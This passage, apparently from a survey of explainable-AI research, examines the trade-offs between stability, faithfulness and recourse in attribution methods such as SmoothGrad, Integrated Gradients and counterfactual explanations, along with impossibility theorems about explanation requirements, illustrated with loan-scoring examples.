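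Another of their theorems shows that a smoothed explanation is no more unstable than the original explanations are on average around the input. That average may be higher than the instability at the input itself, so SmoothGrad can make the explanations of an exponential function less stable without contradicting the theorem.

Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so explanations of an already robust model can be stable without losing faithfulness. For other models, taking a weighted average over nearby inputs makes explanations strictly more stable but may make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods.

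Tan and Tian show that smoothing can reduce faithfulness, not that every amount of smoothing does, so their result is compatible with the improvement on MNIST. The two studies also use different standards. According to Tadesse and colleagues, in a common setting one of Tan and Tian's measures of faithfulness is equivalent to distance from the gradient, so the raw gradient is perfect on that measure.

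The choice of measure also affects results for other kinds of averaging. One extreme gradient can dominate a mean. The slopes 2, 2, 2, 2 and 42 have a mean of 10 but a median of 2. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate the median of the explanations for noisy copies of the input. In their image experiments, the median was more stable than SmoothGrad. Faithfulness changed slightly on the usual measures, which use only the original image, but clearly improved on measures that also use noisy copies.

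#### Stability when the model is retrained

Smoothing can also make explanations more similar across training runs. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their explanations of the same image. The SmoothGrad maps were more alike than the raw gradients, but they differed more from their own networks' gradients.

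Ye and Farnia prove two upper limits. The limit on how much the explanation can depend on a single training example falls as σ grows, while the limit on its distance from the raw gradient rises in proportion to σ. They define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed explanation, so their result cannot show that smoothing makes an explanation more faithful, as measurements of infidelity did on MNIST. But someone who wants to know why a particular network made a mistake may need the details that smoothing removes.

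### Frequencies and the explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the trade-off by treating the model as a sum of waves of different frequencies. SmoothGrad acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps low-frequency waves and weakens high-frequency ones. If the model's predictions depend on the high-frequency waves, the smoothed explanation describes a different model.

They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original model and the smoother one that the explanation describes, added up over the data. The smoother model is often only implicit, so in practice they use a substitute: the difference in average spatial frequency between the raw gradient and the explanation. They measured this for a standard ReLU network and for a similar network that they trained with softplus units, which bend gradually where ReLU has a corner. The values below are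 multiplied by 10,000:

| Explanation | ReLU network: frequency | ReLU network: gap | Softplus network: frequency | Softplus network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The gradient has a gap of zero by definition. A small gap for another method is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two explanations can have the same average frequency but highlight completely different pixels. Integrated Gradients, for example, has almost no gap even though it measures something different from the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues see it as an advantage that the measure ignores shifts in position, but this means an explanation that highlights the wrong part of the image could score as well as one that highlights the right part.

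The table is more useful for comparing the two networks. The softplus network's raw gradient is less grainy than even the SmoothGrad explanation of the ReLU network, and it is the exact gradient of the network it explains.

### Making the model smoother

Smoothing the model instead of the explanation removes the conflict. If a model's slope changes by at most λ per unit of input, its gradient satisfies the stability axiom from the first section. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Zifan Wang, Haofan Wang and colleagues, 2020) identifies conditions of this kind under which gradient-based attributions are robust. This approach doesn't make the explanation less faithful, but the designer has to accept a different model, which may make different predictions.

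One option is to use the blurred model itself, by averaging the original model's predictions over noisy copies of each input. SmoothGrad then estimates the gradient of the model in use. In the loan example with σ = 0.03, averaging would change each score by less than 0.1. An applicant very close to the passing score of 6 could still get a different decision, and the lender would have to run the original model many times for each application.

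Training with softplus units avoids those repeated runs. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that ReLU networks usually learn faster, so they stopped training both kinds of network at a preset accuracy to make the comparison fair. Their results therefore don't show whether the softplus networks would be as accurate after full training.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* also uses softplus, but only to calculate the explanation, while the original ReLU network still makes the predictions. This makes explanations harder to manipulate and needs only one forward and one backward pass. But the explanation again describes a smoother substitute, so it may not be faithful to the original network.

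Adversarial training is a third way to change the model. It trains the network on inputs altered, within a set limit, to cause as much error as possible. Yeh and colleagues show that this indirectly penalises steep and quickly changing gradients. On MNIST, switching from normal to adversarial training reduced the gradient's instability from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Part of the drop in infidelity may arise because an adversarially trained network's output changes less, which makes the errors smaller too.

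Adversarial training can make a model much less accurate. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%. Explanations concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. But they became less stable on a measure that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's outputs. This may be because an adversarially trained model's outputs change less, so the same change in the explanation gives a worse score.

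Bhusal and colleagues then added a step that blurs the signals inside the network during adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, adversarial training alone had raised the gradient's score on this measure from 11.03 to 13.12 (lower is better), and blurring brought it down to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, blurring barely changed the score, from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for the normally trained network.

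## Can an explanation be stable and still sensitive to what matters?

Suppose a lender tells every applicant that income has an attribution of 1 and debts have an attribution of 0. This explanation is perfectly stable, like the extreme case of smoothing in the previous section, but it contains no information about the applicant or even the lender's model. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation gets the best possible score on max-sensitivity, the measure of instability from the first section. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) therefore rules out such explanations in its impossibility theorems by adding the condition that attributions can't stay nearly identical when the model's output changes a lot.

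An explanation should therefore stay the same under some changes and respond to others. Researchers use "sensitivity" in two opposite ways. Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as one of the axioms that a good method satisfies, while Subhash and colleagues use it for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. "Highly sensitive" can therefore be praise or criticism, depending on the paper. Below, "sensitive" describes an explanation that changes when something relevant changes, and "unstable" describes one that changes a lot between similar inputs.

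### Should similar inputs get similar explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave two arguments for input stability. First, an explanation meant to be valid around an input should stay roughly constant there. Second, people may want to use an explanation to predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and a stable explanation can stand in for the model in a small neighbourhood.

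They measured instability at an input x by searching for the nearby input x′ that gives the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where E(x) is the explanation for x. Max-sensitivity uses only the top of this fraction. Dividing by the distance gives a worse score if a tiny change to the input is enough to change the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that no single value was right for every purpose, so they used the measure only to compare methods.

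They tested seven methods on a classifier of handwritten digits, and small changes to the image significantly changed the explanations from all of them, especially LIME. They also altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the two versions looked the same. The classifier gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other, but the gradient explanations were very different. A search for the worst case doesn't show how much explanations usually vary, but the explanations of the digits also varied considerably when the researchers added random noise.

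*ExSum* (2022) replies that input stability generally conflicts with correctness. Its example is a decision tree that first checks whether one feature is above a threshold. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, which may use completely different features. A correct explanation must then differ between the two inputs, even if both branches give the same output.

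Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had considered a similar objection. They imagined an image classifier that relies on the object in every picture but also on background noise in some. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise. Someone who wants to understand both the classifier and the objects it recognises needs an explanation of what the classifier uses consistently, and that explanation may have to be more stable than the classifier. *ExSum* likewise accepts that erratic behaviour makes general patterns harder to find. Stability is therefore a reasonable requirement for a summary of the model, but in debugging it could hide the behaviour the developer is looking for.

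### Does the explanation change when the model changes?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on what a model has learned. A saliency map is a picture of the attributions for an image's pixels. In their parameter randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recalculated the maps each time. If a map looks the same for the trained network and a random one, it can't help anyone debug what the network learned.

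| Method | How it works | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | takes the slope of the output for each pixel | map changed |
| GradCAM | uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer | map changed |
| Guided BackProp | calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit | map barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps | map barely changed |
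| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | multiply a gradient or average gradient by the input or its distance from a baseline | outline of the object stayed visible, but signs changed |

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the attributions. Yeh and colleagues ran a version of the test that randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The rank correlation between pixel attributions before and after was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without them. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, which helps to explain this because it leaves the object's shape in the map whatever the weights are.

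Adebayo and colleagues compared the methods that failed with an edge detector, which ignores the model. The detector's pictures can look like good explanations because the outlines often belong to the object the classifier recognised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested on images responded to randomisation if the method kept the usual gradient calculation, which Guided BackProp modifies.

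Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of these labels but could not learn any real connection between images and labels. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but Guided BackProp still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

#### Criticism of the randomisation test

A trained network and a random one may produce similar saliency maps because both maps are correct. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so both networks might respond to the same pixels. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ between the two networks. In one task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided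 BackProp highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but suspect that the test is too easy to show which methods are better.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a map of random noise does very well on the weight-randomisation test, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity. A constant explanation is equally uninformative but fails this test, because it does not change when the weights are randomised. Random noise is instead very unstable, because it is generated anew for every input.

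Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake surface, the later layers cannot either, so the patch's attribution should be low both before and after randomisation. In their experiments, Guided BackProp did worse than the gradient on the randomisation test but better on a faithfulness measure that blurs parts of the image.

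Their argument about early layers does not cover the last step of the original test, when every layer is random. Guided BackProp's maps barely changed even then, although Yona and Greenfeld's explanation could still apply. The test is therefore most informative when the researcher knows that the right map should change. If the method's map stays the same, that is strong evidence against the method, but a large change is only weak evidence for it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists the test as a measure of fidelity.

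Researchers can also use randomisation to check a measure of explanation quality. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe what activated each autoencoder component, and scored the descriptions by how well they identified the text that activated it. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. Components from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. A high score can therefore show that a description fits a component, but not that the component reflects anything the model learned.

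### Does the explanation ignore what the model ignores?

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a requirement called input invariance. If transforming the input does not affect the model, it should not affect the explanation.

For example, suppose a lender starts adding 10 to every recorded income, and changes the score from 2a − b to 2a − b − 20 to compensate. Every applicant keeps the same score, and the gradient is still (2, −1). But for an applicant whose income was recorded as 3 and is now recorded as 13, gradient × input changes the attribution of income from 6 to 26. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does the same.

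Kindermans and colleagues did this with handwritten digits. One network used pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other used values from −1 to 0, with its first layer adjusted to cancel the shift. The gradient and Guided BackProp gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated Gradients did give identical maps when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel at the lowest value in the data. But when they shifted the pixels by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in those maps too. Someone who controls how the data are prepared could therefore manipulate an explanation without changing any prediction. SmoothGrad gets the same result on this test as the method it averages.

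The fault in Integrated Gradients comes from the baseline. A pixel value of zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so a zero baseline represents a different image in each. If we shift the baseline along with the data, the attributions stay the same. In the loan example, the new baseline income is 10, and the attribution is again 2 × (13 − 10) = 6. Users can make this correction only if they know how the data were shifted.

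Input invariance is also weak evidence that a method responds to relevant changes. Guided BackProp satisfies it in this experiment, and so does a constant explanation.

### The conflict between stability and recourse

For a person who wants a better decision, an explanation should respond to which changes would help them. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that this requirement can conflict with input stability. Their definition of recourse sensitivity has three parts:

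- **Reach:** a user with input x can move to any input y within distance δ, subject to constraints such as being able to change only a few features.
- **Goal:** a utility function u(x, y) measures how much the user benefits from moving to y, and the user is satisfied if it is at least τ. For example, u(x, y) = f(y) − f(x) describes a user who wants to raise their score by τ.
- **Direction:** let T(x) be the set of inputs that are within reach and satisfy the user. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty, φ(x) = α(y − x) for some y in T(x) and some α > 0.

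The attribution therefore has to point towards a change that would work. The definition is permissive because the attribution can have any length, can point towards any change that would work, and can be anything if the user has no such change available. A counterfactual method that always finds the nearest satisfactory input satisfies this definition.

Fokkema and colleagues define robustness as continuity, which means that the attribution never jumps as the input changes gradually. This is weaker than the stability axiom in the first section, which also limits how fast the explanation can change. Their theorem is that, for any δ > 0 and any τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous, under these conditions:

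- The utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- There are two outputs z₁ and z₂ such that moving from z₁ to z₂ would satisfy the user but staying at z₁ would not.
- The user is free to change all features, can change only a limited number, or can move only in certain directions.
- The possible inputs include a straight line segment longer than δ, and the user can move both ways along it.

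#### An example with one feature

Let f(x) = x², and suppose a user can move up to 2 in either direction and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Moving left by 2 changes the output by

(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x

which is at least 1 if x ≤ 0.75. Moving right by 2 changes it by 4 + 4x, which is at least 1 if x ≥ −0.75. Shorter moves in the same direction never work when the full move fails.

| Starting point | Gain from moving left by 2 | Gain from moving right by 2 | Sign the attribution must have |
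|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 0 | negative |
| −0.5 | 6 | 2 | either, but not zero |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | either, but not zero |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | either, but not zero |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | positive |

The attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so a continuous attribution must be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. But everyone in that range can reach their goal, and a zero attribution gives no direction to move in, so it is not recourse sensitive. Therefore, no attribution method can be both continuous and recourse sensitive for this model and user.

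The full proof uses a function that is flat in the middle and changes to a second value on both sides, because x² doesn't work for every utility function. Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to many features by making the model vary only along the line segment.

Making the model smoother removed the conflict in the previous section, but it does not help here. The function x² is already smooth, and its gradient, 2x, is a stable explanation. At x = 0, however, the gradient is zero and gives the user no direction.

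#### How existing methods fail

SmoothGrad also gives 2x for this model, so it too fails at zero. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that a SmoothGrad explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of input, where G is the largest size of the model's gradient and σ is the amount of noise. This guarantees stability for models with a limited gradient, but the theorem of Fokkema and colleagues implies that SmoothGrad must fail to provide recourse for some of these models.

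Integrated Gradients can fail over a much wider range. Fokkema and colleagues use the bell-shaped function f(x) = exp(−x²), a baseline of zero, and a user who wants to reduce the output by some factor. The attribution is f(x) − 1, which is never positive, so it never points to the right. But a user at x = 3 who can move by 2 has to go right, because moving left to 1 would raise the output from about 0.0001 to 0.37. As with the three incomes in the third section, a correct difference from the baseline doesn't show which way to move.

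Counterfactual explanations show people what to change to get a different decision, but they can be unstable. Suppose a model with two features rejects every input inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The nearest accepted input is straight outwards, so a person at (0.01, 0) should increase the first feature, while a person at (−0.01, 0), whose input is almost the same, should decrease it. At the exact centre every direction is equally good, and whichever one we choose, the advice still changes abruptly nearby.

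Fokkema and colleagues also built a model that accepts a profile picture only if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. The model squares the difference between the two average brightnesses, so it behaves like x². For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave every pixel an attribution of zero, although darkening the background would have helped. LIME and SHAP also failed on this picture. In one version, LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value, even though brightening the whole picture equally leaves the contrast unchanged.

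### When are both properties possible?

Fokkema and colleagues prove that an explanation can be both stable and sensitive to what matters if the user wants a particular decision and can change any feature, and if the set of accepted inputs is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Each rejected input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which moves gradually as the rejected input changes.

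The original loan model is an example, because the applicants it approves, those with 2a − b ≥ 6, form a convex set. The smallest change that gets the applicant at (3, 1) approved is (0.4, −0.2), as in the first section, and for a similar applicant at (3.1, 1) it is (0.32, −0.16).

Convexity rules out many realistic models. If a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 4 or debts of zero, an applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 1 is equally close to both thresholds. If their income were slightly higher, the nearest route to approval would be to earn more, but if their debts were slightly lower, it would be to repay them. Exact ties are rare (the tied inputs have zero volume), but Fokkema and colleagues warn against ignoring them, because everyone near a tie has close neighbours who get very different advice.

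The researchers also found exactly when both properties are possible for users who can change only one feature. If the model itself has only one feature and nobody is satisfied with their starting point, both are possible exactly when everyone with an option can be assigned a direction that works, without the group told to move left touching the group told to move right. Whether this can be done depends on how far users can move as well as on the model. If users in the x² example can move by only 0.5, moving left works up to −0.75 and moving right works from 0.75. Nobody in between can gain 1, so their attribution can be zero, and the gradient has both properties. The conflict appears only when users can move far enough for some of them to gain 1 in either direction.

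#### Reporting several directions

An explanation could list every direction that works instead of just one. In the x² example with a reach of 2, it would list "left" below −0.75, "left or right" from −0.75 to 0.75, and "right" above that. Fokkema and colleagues suggest this as a way to make robustness easier to achieve, using a definition of continuity for sets. The list still changes suddenly at −0.75, where moving right begins to work, but users on both sides of that point learn that they can move left, so similar users no longer get opposite advice.

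Another suggestion is to explain the model in terms of more abstract features. For example, the function x² is linear in z = x², so "increase z" is correct advice for everyone. This explanation is stable, but the user still has to work out whether to raise or lower x.

If an explanation must give only one direction, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse over robustness. In the x² example, two users just left and right of zero may get opposite advice, but this harms neither of them because each piece of advice would work for both.

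### Does the conflict extend beyond recourse?

Stability and faithfulness are compatible in the x² example, where the gradient describes the model's local behaviour exactly and also changes gradually. They conflict in the theorem because it requires an explanation to give a direction even where two opposite ones work. The theorem's argument would also apply to other explanations that must give one of two opposite answers and can never give a neutral one.

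*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves a conflict that does not involve recourse. The condition against constant explanations requires an explanation to change when the model's output changes a lot, so an explanation that meets it cannot be stable at an input where the output jumps. The proof needs little more than this condition, but some familiar methods face the same problem. SHAP values satisfy completeness, so if the baseline is fixed, their total must jump by 1 wherever a decision tree's output jumps by 1. The tree's gradient is zero on both sides of the cut, so it is stable but doesn't reflect the jump.

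For continuous models, Fokkema and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that at least one problematic model exists for each kind of user. They expect problematic inputs in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with an added quadratic feature. They did not measure how many people in a real population would be close enough to a jump to get very different advice from someone similar.

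## Which lists of requirements are contradictory?

Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for some models, no explanation can be both continuous and recourse sensitive. Other researchers have proved contradictions within lists of requirements for feature rankings, for saliency maps, and for explanations that give reasons. In each case, weakening one requirement can restore consistency.

### Rankings that survive retraining

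Suppose a lender's data include two nearly identical measures of income, salary and bank deposits. A model can rely mainly on either one and predict equally well, so random choices during training may determine which it uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can then have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
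- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. This is a strict form of retraining stability.
- **Total:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The attributions here measure a feature's overall importance, for example the average size of its SHAP values across the data. Caraker and colleagues call the third property "complete", but it is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

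The proof assumes only that two features have opposite orders of attribution in two of the possible models. For example, salary may have the larger attribution in the first model and deposits in the second. A total ranking must put one of them higher. If it puts salary higher and is stable, salary is also higher for the second model, but a ranking faithful to that model must put deposits higher. Putting deposits higher contradicts the first model in the same way.

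#### How often does the order change?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. On each, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models (sums of many small decision trees) that differed only in their random seed. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair was unstable, meaning that more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority.

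The 68% figure depends partly on the number of features. It was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, which have many more pairs that could be unstable. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% conservative, because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline cases. But they also calculate that a pair whose order truly changes in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, which could inflate the figure when datasets have hundreds of pairs. The datasets came mostly from a benchmark collection, so they may not be typical of commercial data.

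Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. But in loan data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

The theorem also applies to other attribution methods if models still disagree about the order. On the breast cancer data, 41% of all pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does when one feature's values are shuffled.

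#### Averaging and reporting ties

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging each feature's attribution over them, and reporting a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to be reliable. The lender uses the extra models only for the explanation, so its predictions do not change.

In one test on synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced changes of order among correlated features to below 1%. In another, it reduced them from 16–19% to 3–4%. The two measures of tumour size were harder to separate, and their order still changed 30% of the time. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had only 50 in total, so they were probably comparing one average with itself. Their formula suggests that reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

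Averaging feature importance over many models does not give a stable ranking if two features are exactly interchangeable. Two independent averages would still order them differently half the time, however many models each included. The ranking is stable only with a rule for declaring ties.

#### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues checked the core theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. The theorem assumes only the disagreement between models, but their quantitative bounds require further assumptions. For example, they derive that a boosted model gives the dominant feature of a correlated group 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the others, where ρ is the correlation. This result assumes that a particular formula describes how often the trees split on each feature, and that attributions are proportional to the number of splits.

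The Lean proof shows that the bound follows from these assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, while the measured split ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

### Completeness and weak dependence

A second contradiction concerns a single model. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function, w·x + b, in each. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) say in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that an explanation has weak dependence on the input if it depends only on the w and b of the region containing that input. The gradient has this property.

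Integrated Gradients does not. In one of their examples, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Input | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs are in the second region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But the attributions also include the part of the path in the first region, so the more important feature changes from x₂ to x₁.

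If attributions must add up to the output, the conflict is obvious, because constant attributions can't add up to a changing output. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result with a broader definition of completeness, which requires only that the output can be calculated from the explanation and the input together, for instance by multiplying a gradient by the input.

The proof is simplest with one feature. Within a region, the model is wx + b, which has two parameters, but the explanation is a single number, so some models with different parameters must get the same explanation. The gradient, for example, is 2 for both 2x + 1 and 2x + 3, so a user who knows the gradient and that x = 1 cannot tell whether the output is 3 or 5. Any other single-number explanation is also the same for some pair of different models, whose outputs must differ somewhere in the region. The same argument applies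 with D features, because there are D attributions and D + 1 parameters.

The proof also needs an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret don't state, such as that attributions change continuously with the parameters. Without one, an explanation could store two numbers as one by alternating their decimal digits, although nobody could make sense of the result.

#### Adding the bias terms

The conflict disappears if the explanation can include more numbers. Each neuron in a network usually adds a constant, called a bias, to its input. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the output of a ReLU network is exactly

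f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the bⱼ are the biases. Their "full-gradient" explanation consists of the input gradient and the bias terms, bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ. It stays the same within each region, and the output can be calculated from it and the input, so it has both properties.

For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the third section has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 2, the input gradient and the inner bias's contribution are both 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from the outer bias. At x = 0.5, the input contributes 0.5, the outer bias contributes 1, and the inner bias contributes −1, which add up to the correct output of 0.5.

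A large network has too many biases for a user to read, so Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the terms into one picture, called FullGrad. The picture again has one number per pixel, so it can't have both properties. Ignoring the terms' signs when combining them worked well in tests that removed pixels from photographs, but badly when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels.

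### Reasons drawn from a sample

Some explanations give a reason instead of numbers, such as "it gives milk, so it is a mammal". A reason is a set of feature values that is enough to guarantee the model's decision. Checking a reason against every possible input is usually impractical, so many methods check it only against a sample. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study ten axioms for such methods. Eight of them are:

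- **Feasibility:** a reason uses only feature values that the explained case has.
- **Validity:** no case in the sample fits the reason but has a different decision.
- **Success:** every case gets at least one reason.
- **Coherence:** reasons for different decisions can never fit the same possible case, even one outside the sample.
- **Irreducibility:** if any value is removed from a reason, it fits a case in the sample with a different decision.
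- **Completeness:** the method reports every valid reason. This is yet another meaning of the word.
- **Monotonicity:** enlarging the sample never removes a reason.
- **Counter-monotonicity:** enlarging the sample never adds a reason.

The other two are versions of irreducibility and completeness that refer to all possible cases instead of the sample.

Feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility contradict each other. The example that Amgoud and colleagues use to prove this can be restated as a lender with three applicants in its sample:

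| Applicant | Has a guarantor | Owns a home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | no | yes | secured loan |
| Ben | yes | no | guaranteed loan |
| Cat | no | no | refusal |

Ann needs a reason, and her only irreducible one is "owns a home". "No guarantor" is not valid because it also fits Cat, and adding it to "owns a home", which is already valid, would be unnecessary. Similarly, Ben's only irreducible reason is "has a guarantor". But a new applicant with both a home and a guarantor would fit both reasons, which lead to different decisions, so coherence fails.

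The proof assumes that reasons are valid, but this follows from the other axioms. If Ann's reason also fitted Cat, Cat would fit both that reason and her own, which would violate coherence.

Amgoud and colleagues found five minimal contradictory sets among the axioms, treating feasibility and validity as essential. The methods that remain possible include four broad types:

| What the method reports | Reasons for Ann and Ben | Main property lost |
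|---|---|---|
| Every valid reason | short and long reasons for both | coherence and irreducibility |
| Only irreducible reasons | "owns a home"; "has a guarantor" | coherence |
| Coherent reasons for every case | a longer reason for at least one of them | irreducibility |
| Coherent, irreducible reasons where possible | no reason for at least one of them | success |

They prefer to keep both success, because laws give people a right to an explanation, and coherence, because reasons should not be wrong. This means accepting reasons with unnecessary details, sometimes many. On a dataset of 101 zoo animals, "gives milk" is an irreducible reason for classifying an antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is one for classifying a crow as a bird. These two reasons are incoherent because an animal could in principle have both features. One coherent method, which keeps only reasons that conflict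 with no other valid reason, needed 14 of the 16 features to explain the antelope's classification.

Another coherent method fits a decision tree that matches the model's predictions on the whole sample, then explains the tree instead of the model. Its explanation was "gives milk" for the antelope and "has feathers and does not give milk" for the crow. But the tree's predictions may differ from the model's for other animals, so these reasons may be false outside the sample.

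### Counterfactuals

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, carry out a similar study of counterfactuals. Three of their nine axioms are general: success, non-triviality (no explanation is empty) and equivalence (cases with the same decision get the same explanations). The other six are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | the explanation uses only values that the case has |
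| Coreness | it uses only values shared by every case with the same decision |
| Sceptical validity | replacing the listed values with any others, and changing nothing else, changes the decision |
| Novelty | it uses only values that the case lacks |
| Strong validity | every possible case with the listed values gets a different decision |
| Weak validity | giving this case the listed values changes its decision |

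In their example, a classifier recommends where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Success, feasibility and sceptical validity contradict each other here. On a freezing day, the classifier sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema. "Freezing" fails as an explanation because the classifier would still recommend the cinema on a mild day. "Reading" fails because it would still recommend the cinema if the friend liked climbing. "Freezing and reading" also fails, because it would send a friend who likes skiing to the cinema on a mild day. No set of this case's own values works, so the method cannot give an explanation.

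Amgoud and Cooper identify seven contradictory sets and show that some method satisfies every other combination, once they take into account that some axioms imply others. They also find five types of counterfactual:

| Type | Defining axioms | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | coreness, non-triviality | the beach requires a hot day | no |
| Local necessary reason | feasibility, sceptical validity | for a climber on a mild day, any other temperature would rule out the mountain | no |
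| Global sufficient reason | strong validity | "freezing and skiing" always rules out the cinema | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | novelty, strong validity | for the reader on a freezing day, "hot" would rule out the cinema, whatever the activity | no |
| Credulous sufficient reason | novelty, weak validity | for the same reader, "skiing" would change the cinema to the mountain | yes |

Nearly all existing methods, including those that search for the nearest input with a different decision, give credulous sufficient reasons. Such a reason holds only if everything else stays the same. If the day turned mild, a preference for skiing would no longer rule out the cinema. A loan applicant who reaches the suggested income could still be refused if their debts have grown. A sceptical sufficient reason would avoid this problem, but one may not exist.

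Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this claim on earlier research in cognitive science and did not test it with users. A practical disadvantage is that a necessary reason shows people what to change but not what to change it to.

### What do the contradictions show?

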